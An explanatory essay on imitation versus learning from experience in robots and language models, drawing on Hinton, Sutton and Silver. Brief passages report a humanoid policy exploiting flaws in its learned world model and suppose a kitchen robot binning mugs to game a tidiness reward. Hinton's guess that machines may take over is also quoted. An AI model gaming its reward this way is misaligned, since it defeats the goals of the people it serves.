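# Whether robots and other agents that learn from their own experience can form world models beyond imitation of human data

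## Imitation, experience and world models

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded behaviour, such as the movements of a person steering a robot or the next word in a writer's sentence. Learning from experience trains a system on the results of its own actions, in a game, a simulation or the physical world. Today's language models begin with imitation because people have left behind so much text to copy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects systems that only copy people to stay close to human ability, and systems that gather their own data to go well past it. The question is whether agents that act in the world, especially robots, can also learn more than people know and form models of the world that no human data contains.

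For example, a robot arm has to push a cup across a table to a mark without knocking it over. At each moment, it observes a situation $s$ (called a "state" in the literature) through its camera and joint sensors, and picks an action $a$, a small movement of the hand. It picks using a policy, $\pi(a \mid s,\theta)$, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's adjustable numbers, $\theta$. The robot could learn from recordings of a person pushing the cup or from its own attempts to push it.

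### Learning from recordings

For the recordings, a person takes over the arm with a joystick and pushes the cup to the mark a few hundred times, while a computer stores each situation together with the action the person chose in it. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the standard training method, behavioural cloning, by working out how probable the demonstrator's actions are under the robot's current policy. For $n$ recorded pairs, treated as independent, that probability is a product:

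$$L(\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i \mid s_i,\theta)$$

Long products of small numbers are awkward to compute with. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign makes better copying give a smaller number:

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i,\theta)$$

Suppose the person nudged the cup to the left. If the policy gave that nudge a probability of 0.9, the pair adds about 0.1 to the loss; at 0.5 it adds 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to lower the total loss. For continuous actions, such as the speed of the hand, Santana uses the squared distance between the person's action and the network's. Minimising this distance is equivalent to minimising the probability-based loss if the network's output is the centre of a bell curve of fixed width.

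This formula has no term for whether the cup reaches the mark. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes this part of the definition of imitation, in which the imitator aims to come close to the expert's score on a reward it never observes. A robot that learns from a demonstrator who habitually overshoots and corrects will therefore do the same. Small errors can also accumulate. If the hand touches the cup slightly off centre, the cup turns, the robot is in a situation that the recordings hardly cover, and its next action is likely to be worse. In the standard analysis, the resulting shortfall can grow with the square of the number of steps. But Foster and colleagues proved that with the logarithmic loss it need grow only in proportion to the number of steps, provided that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and that a single network,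 capable of representing the demonstrator, is used for every step.

Put the words so far in place of the situation, and the next word in place of the action, and the same formula trains a language model:

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\theta)$$

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) states that next-token prediction (a token is a word or a piece of one) is behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, applied to text. The difference from robotics is that when a writer adds a word, the next situation is the old text plus that word, whereas when a robot pushes a cup, the next situation also depends on friction, the cup's weight and the shape of its base.

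### Learning from results

Now take the recordings away and let the robot push. Somebody has to decide what counts as success, and writes a reward: 1 when the cup stands on the mark, 0 at every other moment, perhaps −1 if it falls over. Reinforcement learning is learning from experience by making actions that led to higher reward more likely. Its objective is the expected total reward over an attempt of $H$ steps:

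$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right]$$

The expectation is an average over everything that varies between attempts, such as where the cup starts and which actions the policy samples. Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that quick solutions count for more. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives an example in which a factor of 0.99 makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

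The mechanics are closer to copying than one might expect. REINFORCE, a classical algorithm that Santana also covers, changes the policy in this direction:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} G_t\,\nabla \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\theta)\right]$$

$\nabla$ gives the direction of steepest increase, and $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onward. If every $G_t$ were 1 and the person's actions replaced the robot's, the formula would be behavioural cloning. Weighting by $G_t$ allows a push that no demonstrator tried to become more probable if it works. But the robot has to try that push by chance first, which may take a very long time when the only reward is at the mark. The robot also still depends on people, since a person chose the mark and wrote the reward.

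The published task nearest to the cup is Push-T, in which a robot with a single point of contact pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. Xie, Chen and Goldberg (2026), in *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics*, compared a policy cloned from 200 human demonstrations with controllers written by a coding agent, Claude Code running the model Fable 5. The agent had no demonstrations. It wrote a program, ran it in simulation, looked at the failures and revised the code, which is learning from experience but not strictly reinforcement learning. Using camera images, the cloned policy succeeded in 62.5% of trials and the agent's controller in 97.2%. The agent's controller succeeded every time when it received the block's exact position. The cloned policy often came close, covering 87% of the target on average, while success required 95%.

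This result only partly supports learning from experience. All of the work took place in simulation, and the agent started with a language model that had already learned geometry and control engineering from human text, so its practice depended heavily on earlier imitation.

### Predicting what a push will do

A policy can push the cup well without containing any prediction of where the cup will go. A world model supplies that prediction: it is internal structure that lets a system predict what will happen, in particular what its own actions will cause. In its simplest form it gives the probability of the next situation, given the present one and an action:

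$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

With such a model the robot can compare several pushes before making any of them. Psychology has a similar idea, the mental model, which goes back to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also starts with the example of a cup: before reaching for one, a person anticipates its weight and shapes the hand to suit. Such anticipation is coarse and seldom resembles a picture. The paper's definition therefore allows the predicted state to be whatever matters for the task, whether pixels, object positions or only future rewards. It also allows the model to use the whole history of the attempt, since a single camera frame rarely shows everything.

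Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that it now covers video predictors and even "implicit predictive structures inside large policies". A video generator can produce a convincing video of a sliding cup and still be of little use to a robot if the cup slides the same way however the hand moves.

Engineers can fit a world model to recorded demonstrations, which contain situations, actions and next situations, or to an agent's own experience. Learning from experience does not require a world model, however, since REINFORCE does it without predicting the next situation. A robot's own practice changes which pushes appear in the data.

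Some designs include the world model as a separate part. Zidan, Pan and colleagues, in *World Models* (2026), trace this to a control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction* (2016), Chelsea Finn, Ian Goodfellow and Sergey Levine applied the idea to robots. They recorded 57,000 interactions in which ten robot arms pushed hundreds of objects around in bins, and used the recordings to train a network to predict the video a given movement will produce. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Schmidhuber trained a large network to model simulated environments, then trained a small controller to act with its help.

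Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to real robots in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*. They recorded unstructured play, including four hours for a physical version of Push-T, fitted a world model to the recordings, and trained policies by reinforcement learning entirely inside that model, without behavioural cloning. The Push-T policy succeeded in nine of ten real trials. When a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a soccer goal, their policy succeeded in nine of ten trials and behavioural cloning in six, although the cloned policy never got the cube fully into the goal and the team counted getting it close as a success. When a humanoid had to lift a box, their policy succeeded eight times and behavioural cloning seven, too small a difference to be meaningful with ten trials each.

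The humanoid's world model was also wrong in places. During training, the policy found movements that made the box jump into the robot's hand in the model. The team ran these policies on the physical robot, recorded what happened and retrained the model. They repeated this cycle seven times.

### Models that nobody built in

A world model may also arise inside a network trained for something else. The cloned cup policy's loss concerns only hand movements, but predicting a skilled person's movements may be easier for a network that encodes where the cup is and how heavy it is. A representation is the pattern of activity by which a network encodes something about its input or surroundings. To look for one, researchers use a probe, a small model that they train to predict a given fact from the network's internal activity. For the cup, they would run the policy on many pushes, record the activity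 $z$ and the cup's true weight each time, and fit a simple formula such as $w \cdot z + b$ to predict the weight from $z$. If the formula also predicts the weight on pushes left out of the fitting, the activity carries information about weight.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews why a successful probe proves less than it seems to. The probe may have memorised its training examples, so some researchers retrain it on random labels and check how accurate it remains. Even if the probe hasn't memorised them, its success shows only a correlation, and the network may encode the cup's weight without using it.

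Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria for judging a network's internal model, which researchers detect by using a simple probe to read a fact from the network's representation. They count the model as learned only if an equally simple probe cannot read the same fact from the raw input, and as emergent only if such a probe cannot read it from the output. They call it causal if it accounts for some of what the network does, which researchers test by altering the representation. In one of their examples, a network that predicts the next character of product reviews has a single neuron that tracks the reviewer's mood. Fixing that neuron at one produced positive text, and fixing it at zero produced negative text.

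They argue that good behaviour does not prove that a system has a world model, since a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without modelling the game. Their criteria cover only the present state of the world and leave the effects of actions to later work. If a probe finds a cup's position in a network, that shows the network represents where the cup is, but not that it can predict what a push will do.

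### Bodies and experience

An embodied agent senses and acts through a physical or simulated body. *Exploring Embodied Multimodal Large Models* (2025) includes robots, self-driving cars and virtual characters in this category, and *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) adds wearable devices that perceive their surroundings. Having a body and learning from one's own actions are separate properties, and an agent can have either one without the other.

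| | Learns only from recorded human data | Learns from the results of its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Has a body | A robot arm that copies demonstrations of cup-pushing | A robot arm that practises pushing the cup for reward |
| Has no body | A language model that predicts the next word of human text | A chess program that trains by self-play, that is, against copies of itself |

Applying evidence from one cell to another requires an argument. AlphaZero reached superhuman chess through self-play, which shows what an agent can learn from experience when its designers supply the exact rules. A robot handling objects on a tabletop is given no such rules. Real systems can also fit in more than one column. For example, the policies that Amigo and colleagues trained learned from their own actions, but most of those actions took place inside a model fitted to recordings.

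### Three senses of "beyond imitation"

A robot goes beyond imitation in performance if it does a task better than the people whose data it copied, for example by getting the cup to the mark faster or spilling less. This is the easiest sense to measure, though the robot has to be compared with those people. Xie and colleagues compared their agent with a policy cloned from people, which may well be easier to beat than the people themselves.

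An agent goes beyond imitation in information when it knows facts about the world that the human data does not settle. If recordings of an opaque cup would look the same whether it was full or empty, studying them cannot reveal which it is, but one push might. In *Phys2Real* (2025), a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block with a weight at its top or bottom, and the block responds differently because the weight's position changes its centre of mass. Such facts can be ordinary ones that the demonstrator could have learned with the same push, so their absence from the data does not mean that no human knows them.

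A world model can also go beyond imitation in its concepts, by using representations that people do not have. For example, a practised robot might encode a combination of friction, tilt and speed that predicts when a cup will topple but has no name in any language. This sense of "beyond imitation" is the hardest to test, because a probe needs labels, and people can label only what they already have a concept for. If a probe fails to find "weight" in a model, that does not show that the model uses an unfamiliar concept instead.

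Evidence that an agent performs well, has formed new concepts or has gained new information is not evidence for the other two. The Push-T agent's first controller pushed through the block's centre of mass to slide it and off centre to turn it. This is textbook mechanics, so the agent's high score is not evidence that it formed new concepts. Similarly, a robot that has just sensed that a cup is full has new information but may still knock the cup over.

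## Hinton's case for learning from one's own experience

Hinton has set out his view in lectures and interviews since early 2023, mostly while talking about language models. It grew out of a project in his last years at Google, when he tried to run large models on analog hardware using about 30 watts, as a brain does, instead of a megawatt. He told the interviewer Joel Hellermark, in Sana's *Rethinking AI’s power and limits*, that he never made it work, but that trying gave him a new respect for digital computers. Learning on analog hardware exploits the quirks of one device, so the result is useless on any other, whereas a digital model runs identically on any number of machines.

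Hinton built a public lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence", around this contrast and gave it on May 25, 2023, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). In the abstract, published in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence*, he concludes that digital computers running at large scale are "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than brains. His argument is about hardware and knowledge sharing, so it would apply equally to machines that never physically interact with the world.

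Hinton made perhaps his most direct remark about physical experience at the University of Toronto on October 27, 2023, when he said that neural networks "could also learn much faster if they manipulated the physical world" (Sorensen, 2023, *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*). This single sentence is about speed and does not address whether robots would learn anything that people don't know. A case that they would has to combine several arguments that Hinton makes separately, some of which are stronger than others.

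### Understanding without a body

Hinton thinks that predicting the next word already forces a network to understand. He explained why to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, after winning the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. A crude predictor could keep a table of common phrases and guess "chips" after "fish and". The table doesn't help when the text is an unfamiliar question and the next word begins the answer. To predict that word really well, a system has to understand the question.

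The argument is about what excellent prediction would require. An actual network may predict well enough to achieve a low loss and still misunderstand some things, such as what happens to a cup when a finger pushes it near the rim. We have to test the network to find out whether it understands cups.

If a system can learn to understand from text alone, it does not strictly need a body, and Hinton accepts this. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* (January 2023), host Brooke Gladstone asked him whether machines could think without sensing and moving. He said they could in principle, but that in practice it is much easier to build an intelligent system with sensory input.

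Hinton told Hellermark that a network that could see, reach out, pick objects up and turn them over would understand objects better and need less language to do it. Trying to pick things up would also produce training data about what happens when one does. A world model needs this kind of data, and nobody has to label it. Hinton pointed out to Mounk that text doesn't need separate labels either, because the next word in the document serves as the label. For a robot, the next camera image or the next force on the fingertips can serve as the label. Hinton finds it plausible that brains learn this way, by predicting the next thing they see and hear.

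He also told Hellermark about a robot he saw in Edinburgh in 1973, which assembled a toy car from parts laid out separately. When someone left the parts in a pile, its vision system could not interpret them, so it scattered them with a swing of its gripper and then assembled the car. Hinton told this as a story about emotion, since a person who did that would seem cross. But it also shows a robot acting to make a scene interpretable, which a system that only watches cannot do.

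Hinton says only that a body makes learning easier. He told Hellermark that a system could learn a very good model from language alone, and he noted that GPT-4 could handle some spatial problems before it had any images. On this view, handling objects reduces the data a system needs. His view is consistent with the stronger claim that handling objects could also reveal facts that no text contains, such as the weight of a particular cup, but he doesn't make that claim.

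### Where copying stops

Hinton used the game of Go to explain the limits of imitation in a StarTalk interview with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed and dated February 28, 2026. Early Go programs with neural networks copied the moves of experts. He said that this way "you're never going to get that much better than the experts", and that the supply of expert moves also runs out. Later programs played against themselves and kept improving, because they could always generate more data about which moves were good. He compared this to a plutonium reactor that makes its own fuel. He argued that predicting the next word of a document has the same limit as copying expert moves, because it is very much like predicting an expert's next move.

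The formula for behavioural cloning shows where such a limit would come from. Write $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator's own probabilities and $\pi$ for the network's. With unlimited recordings, the average loss in a situation $s$ is

$$-\sum_a \pi_E(a\mid s)\ln \pi(a\mid s)$$

and it is lowest when $\pi$ equals $\pi_E$. Suppose a demonstrator, facing a cup that should go left, pushes it left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. A network that reproduces those proportions has a loss of 0.61. A network that pushes left 99% of the time would do the task better, but its loss is 1.39, so training moves it back toward the demonstrator's mistakes. More recordings and a bigger network make the copy more exact, and an exact copy performs as well as the original.

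An imitator can still outperform the person it copies, which is presumably why Hinton says "that much better" and not "better". In the example, an engineer could set the trained network to always take its most probable action. It would then push left every time and do better than the person.

However, Hinton told Hellermark that he didn't think self-play was "entirely necessary", because big networks "can do much better than their training data". As evidence he cited an old experiment of his in which a network learned to read handwritten digits from examples with half the labels wrong, and got its own error down to 5% or less. He did agree with Hellermark that self-play might be the component that language models lack, and said it was a large part of what made AlphaGo's creative moves possible.

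This is consistent with what he said on StarTalk only if both statements are read narrowly. The digit network made fewer errors than its data contained because the right answer was still the most common one among similar examples. Copying can't recover a move that no Go expert considers, or a way of handling cups that no demonstrator has tried, because the data has no examples of either. So a network that copies may well make fewer mistakes than its teachers but still miss whatever all of them miss. On this reading both statements are true, but the experiment doesn't support the point for which Hinton raised it. Filtering out wrong labels can't replace self-play in finding AlphaGo's move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake.

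Another argument from the conversation with Hellermark is harder to fit with the limit. Hinton says that a large language model has to pack a great deal of knowledge into its connections, and saves room by finding structure that different subjects share. His example is that GPT-4 could explain why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. A hotter heap produces heat faster, just as a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. Hinton thinks such models have found hundreds of analogies that people haven't noticed, and that bigger models will be "even more creative than people".

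If so, a system trained only to copy text could form concepts that go beyond imitation. This is consistent with the Go argument if the limit on imitation applies within each subject. A model that has copied both physicists and gardeners might make a connection that few of them would make, and still be no better than they are at physics or gardening. But Hinton could recognise the compost heap analogy as correct because he already understood it, and his claim that there are hundreds of analogies nobody has noticed is a prediction.

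His view seems to have shifted in emphasis more than it reversed. He also told Hellermark that language models would have to start using reasoning to correct their intuitions, which would give them more training data than "just mimicking what people did". By February 2026 he was presenting this kind of reasoning as the way past a limit that he now stated without qualification.

### Learning from contradictions

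Self-play needs a game with a winner, which ordinary language doesn't have, so Hinton proposes using consistency instead. A network would reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion, then check whether it believes the conclusion too. If it doesn't, it should change its view of the conclusion, its view of a premise, or its way of reasoning. Believing a statement can simply mean giving it a high probability.

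Hinton draws on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which corrected quick judgements of a position by working through what might happen next. His simplest example, given to Mounk, is a five-year-old who thinks there must be a biggest number. The child then notices that adding one gives a bigger number and drops the idea without needing any new facts.

The proposal relies on the view that reasoning happens partly in words, which would let a network write out its beliefs and compare them. Hinton came to this view gradually. In the January 2023 interview with On the Media, he dismissed as "complete nonsense" Noam Chomsky's view that thought is close to language. He said words merely point to the patterns of activity in which thinking happens. By the time he spoke to Hellermark, he had changed his mind "a bit" and agreed that people reason in natural language, though with rich patterns of activity behind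 each word.

A contradiction shows that something is wrong without showing what. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.9 to the statement that a certain mug is full, and 0.9 to the statement that the mug will resist a light push if it is full. Then the probability that it will resist the push must be at least

$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

If the network puts that probability at 0.3, its beliefs are inconsistent. It could restore consistency by raising the 0.3 to 0.81. It could also lower either 0.9 to about 0.33, and so predict that the mug is probably empty or that full mugs usually slide. All three repairs are equally consistent, but at most one may be true of the mug, and checking them requires pushing the mug or looking inside.

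The rules of Go and chess determine who wins, and a proof establishes that a mathematical statement is true. Hinton told Mounk that learning by hunting for contradictions works "very well in closed worlds", and he counted mathematics as a kind of closed world. AI systems have now proved long-open conjectures, so his optimism about mathematics looks justified, though a system can find a proof without having learned this way. A kitchen is not closed in this sense, because no set of rules written beforehand determines how much a mug weighs.

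So this kind of learning could improve an agent's performance, and perhaps its concepts, by working out what its data already implies. It cannot supply information that the data neither contains nor implies. A robot could also use contradictions to choose its next experiment, such as pushing the mug described above. Hinton's proposal is about text, however, and it appeals to him because it needs no external data.

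It is unclear how far language models already learn this way. On StarTalk, Hinton said he believed that Google's Gemini was "already starting to work like this". He added that he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had discussed the idea a few years earlier and both believed in it. He described no experiment that compared a model with and without such training.

### Ten thousand copies

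Hinton's remaining argument is about how much experience a digital system can collect. People pass on knowledge by talking. The listener adjusts until they might have said the same sentences, which is itself a slow form of imitation. Copies of a digital system can directly exchange the changes to their connection strengths. In the interview with On the Media, Hinton used the example of 10,000 copies on 10,000 computers. In the abstract of a talk that November, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) gave this sharing as the reason chatbots can learn "thousands of times more than any one person".

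It works as follows. All $N$ copies start with the same connection strengths $\theta$. Copy $i$ sees its own data, on which its loss is $L_i(\theta)$, and computes a small change that would lower the loss. Here $\eta$ is the size of the step:

$$\Delta_i=-\eta\,\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

Every copy then makes the average change:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i$$

Because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss, copies that saw equal amounts of data end up exactly where a single network would after one step on all the data. This holds only if they share after every step. Copies that train alone for a long time drift apart, and averaging them may then give a network worse than any of them. In the conversation with Hellermark, Hinton describes each copy doing only "a tiny bit of learning" before sharing.

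The same result means that robots don't have to exchange connection strengths to combine the experience of many bodies in one model. They could send their recordings to one place and let a single network learn from all of them.

Hinton puts a human life at about 2 billion seconds. Tyson objected that this is only 63 years, and Hinton replied that only the order of magnitude mattered. Suppose that 10,000 robots each work 20 hours a day, which leaves four hours for charging and repairs:

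$$10{,}000 \times 20 \times 3{,}600 = 720 \text{ million seconds per day}$$

$$\frac{2{,}000 \text{ million}}{720 \text{ million}} \approx 2.8 \text{ days}$$

The fleet logs a human lifetime, including sleep, in under three days. A single robot on the same schedule would need 76 years. The fleet would need about seven and a half years to log a thousand lifetimes, which is closer to the advantage that Hinton says language models have over people.

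However, a large part of that experience may be repetition. In an interview that The Singju Post also transcribed, the comedian Jon Stewart asked Hinton whether identical copies wouldn't all come up with the same answer. Hinton agreed that on the same data they would, and that the gain comes from the copies looking at different data. Most cases lie between identical and unrelated data, and a standard formula for averages of correlated measurements covers them. If the errors in any two robots' proposed changes have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ robots are worth

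$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 robots are worth 99, and a million robots are worth 100. Identical copies also tend to act identically, so some correlation comes with the design. A fleet that pushes the same cup across 10,000 similar tables has far less to share than its hours suggest. It would do better with different homes and objects, and with some deliberate variety in what the robots try.

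Differences between robots' bodies are a further problem. Hinton says that one person's connection strengths are useless in another's brain because they fit the peculiarities of particular neurons. A robot's computer is digital, but its motors, joints and rubber fingertips have peculiarities too. For example, one arm's pushes might land two millimetres too far to the left because a joint is worn, while another's land two millimetres too far to the right. The corrections they need are equal and opposite, so the average is zero and neither arm improves.

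This problem seems manageable. A network that also receives a record of its arm's recent movements can learn to correct for each arm separately, and any arm can use the knowledge that full cups are heavy. Finn, Goodfellow and Levine trained one video predictor on pushes by ten robot arms, so pooling data from different arms works at least on that scale. But the perfect sharing Hinton describes applies to what the network computes, and only partly to what the body then does.

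The most serious objection is that more hours of experience do not necessarily give a robot more knowledge. On StarTalk, Hinton explained that a network gets much less information from reinforcement than from labelled examples. With a thousand categories, being told the right one provides up to 10 bits. Being told only "right" or "wrong" provides at most one bit, and about 0.01 bits when the guess has one chance in a thousand. Similarly, a robot that gets a reward only when the cup reaches the mark learns little from most attempts. If each attempt takes 30 seconds, the whole fleet collects 24 million successes or failures a day, but these contain very little information if nearly all are failures. Predicting what the camera will show next avoids this problem because the robot can learn from every moment, though many consecutive images are almost the same.

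Hinton's comparison of brains with networks also makes the fleet look less impressive. A person has about 100 trillion connections and only a few billion seconds to train them, so the brain has to learn a lot from each experience. A large language model has about a trillion connections and trillions of examples. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to change each connection, is good at packing a huge amount of experience into relatively few connections. If each robot learns by backpropagation and gets one useful example per second, a human lifetime of fleet experience amounts to 2 billion examples, and the fleet would need almost four years to collect one trillion.

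In *thoughts on sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh similarly criticizes language models as highly inefficient because they usually train on the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. At 20 hours a day, the 10,000 robots would take over a year to accumulate even ten thousand years of experience. They might still learn things in that time that no person knows, because no person has pushed so many cups. But if a machine needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn the same thing, having a thousand times as much gives it no advantage.

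### Experiments and guesses

In these conversations, the experiments of his own that Hinton describes involve learning from data that people supplied. In 1986 he and his colleagues showed that backpropagation could learn the meanings of words in a toy example. The digit experiment showed that a network could be more accurate than the flawed labels it was trained on. In about 2011 he, Ilya Sutskever and James Martens trained a network to predict Wikipedia one character at a time, and were amazed that it seemed to understand anything. His evidence that a system can surpass its teachers by learning from data it generates itself comes from game-playing programs. His expectation that robots can do the same is reasonable, but he offers no experiment to support it.

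Hinton acknowledges that such expectations are worth little in the long run. In January 2023 he was reluctant to predict more than about five years ahead. In 2026 he compared forecasting to driving in fog, where you can clearly see a car 100 yards away but not one at 200 yards. He told the Toronto audience that machines would probably become much more intelligent than people and take over, and called this "my best guess and I hope I'm wrong".

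Hinton's past mistakes suggest that the case for robots could fail on the amount of experience they need. When Sutskever kept saying that bigger networks would work better, Hinton thought it "a bit of a copout", and he now says that Sutskever was basically right. In 1986 Hinton believed that backpropagation would soon solve vision and language. He was right about the method, but he told Mounk that it needed a million times as much data and computing power. The web eventually provided the data. No such store of robot experience exists, and if robots needed a million human lifetimes of practice, the fleet of 10,000 would take about 7,600 years to get it.

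## Sutton and Silver's case that imitation is the wrong foundation

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks copying people is the wrong place to start, whereas Hinton treats it as a useful start that eventually runs into a limit. Sutton's former student David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, has founded a company on the same idea as Sutton's. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton share Hinton's view that human data runs out, and add that its replacement has to improve as the agent does. A fixed program for producing synthetic data doesn't improve in this way, but experience does, because a better agent reaches situations that a worse one never sees. For example, a robot that can push one cup to a mark can start finding out what happens when it pushes two.

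### An agent in the era of experience

The agent Silver and Sutton propose would learn from one continuous stream of actions and observations, for years if necessary, whereas a language model typically retains little from one conversation to the next. Their example is a health assistant that monitors a person's sleep and activity for months. A long stream also lets an agent take actions that have short-term drawbacks but help later.

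The agent's actions and observations would be "grounded", meaning that it affects and senses its environment directly instead of only exchanging text with a user. It doesn't need a body to do this, and the agents in the paper mostly run code, operate computers and control instruments such as a telescope or a laboratory's robotic arm.

The agent's rewards would also be grounded, meaning they would depend on what happens rather than on an expert's opinion of what ought to work. If an expert rates cake recipes only by reading them, the agent can never learn that an odd-looking recipe is delicious, but it can if someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted. A person supplies the reward in both cases, but the eater's feedback is grounded because it is based on the result.

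The agent would also plan from experience, using a world model that it keeps correcting. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and they warn that copying human reasoning also copies its errors. Five thousand years ago, an agent that copied people might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. People needed contact with the real world to get past ways of thinking like this one.

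That history supports a weaker conclusion than "imitation is the wrong foundation", because the physicists who went beyond Newton first learned his mechanics from teachers and books. The paper doesn't rule out starting from human knowledge. Its example of learning from experience, the theorem prover AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 human proofs before generating 100 million more, and the paper allows an agent to use a language model's computations while planning. The stronger claim comes from Sutton's interviews and Silver's company.

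### Deciding what to reward

A game has a winner, but "keep my kitchen tidy" has no obvious score. Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that is itself a neural network:

$$r_t=f_\phi(x_t,g)$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent has measured and what the user has told it, $g$ is the user's goal, and $\phi$ is the network's adjustable numbers. The agent learns to get more reward $r$, while a slower process adjusts $\phi$ whenever the user is dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback therefore guides a large amount of the agent's practice.

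Suppose the kitchen robot's reward depends on how few objects are left on the counter, so the robot throws the dirty mugs in the bin. The user complains, $\phi$ changes, and the robot stops. This works when people notice the mistake and can tolerate its consequences. If the robot puts mugs away damp and the cupboard goes mouldy months later, the user may never connect the two. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

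The difficulty matters less for world models than for behaviour, since a robot can learn how far a cup slides without a reward. But the reward still influences where the robot goes and what it tries, and so which parts of the world it learns about.

### Surprise

In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton about Hinton's argument that predicting so much text must force a network to build a world model. In the interview transcript, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton flatly disagrees. He says that people have models of the world, whereas a language model mimics people and can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

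By a prediction Sutton means something that events can correct. Suppose a robot expects a push to move a cup 10 cm, and the cup moves 6. If the robot corrects a tenth of the error each time, it will expect 9.6 cm next time. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed, does the same for long-term success. A value function $V$ estimates the total future reward from each situation, and the surprise at each step is

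$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If capturing a chess piece raises the estimated chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, then with $\gamma=1$ and no immediate reward the surprise is 0.2. It reinforces the capture at once, long before the game ends. Sutton thinks the same mechanism could guide an agent through a goal that takes ten years.

Patel objected that next-token prediction also involves making a prediction and updating on surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. This is true of a model in use, but it is too broad a claim about training, because documents record consequences as well as opinions. A laboratory notebook records how a mixture reacted, and a transcript includes the reply to a question, so a network that learns to predict these documents has to predict the results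 and replies too.

Still, training on text only corrects the network's predictions of what people write. If most documents that mention some kind of cup wrongly call it stable, the network learns to call it stable too, even though pushing the cup once could reveal the mistake. Text also leaves out the results of the network's own actions and anything people never wrote down.

Most language models' weights stay fixed after training. A model that reads that the cup tipped over can use this for the rest of the conversation, which Patel counts as a partial form of continual learning. In a later reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he suggested that further training during use might supply the rest, and nothing in principle prevents this. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, acknowledges that the coding tool Cursor has updated its models' weights from users' behaviour,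 though it pools data from many users and so can't easily learn what one of them wants.

Sutton also denies that language models have goals. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and says that predicting tokens doesn't count as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* accepts that continual learning from real interaction might be a better approach, but objects that Sutton doesn't use words in their usual sense. Part of this dispute is about definitions. When Patel pointed to models that reinforcement learning had trained to solve olympiad problems, Sutton agreed that they could have the goal of finding a proof. But like Hinton, he sets mathematics apart from the physical world, because the rules of mathematics are known in advance. So AI's success in mathematics doesn't refute his argument, which is most relevant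 to robots.

### Whether children imitate

Sutton told Patel that no basic process of animal learning resembles imitation. Infants wave their arms and move their eyes, and nobody shows them which muscles to use. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for any individual to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small thing on top of trial and error.

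In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Javed sharpened the argument about muscles. He said that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does to pronounce "Paris", a different sound would come out, because their bodies differ. This is an obstacle for a robot that learns from videos of people. It is much less of one when a person steers the robot's own arm with a joystick, because the recording then contains the commands that worked on that arm, a kind of instruction that a baby can't get.

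### A world too big to learn in advance

In the same conversation, Sutton and Javed explained their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, so everything an agent believes is an approximation, often a poor one. An agent therefore does best to fit its approximations to the part of the world it is in and refit them when it moves.

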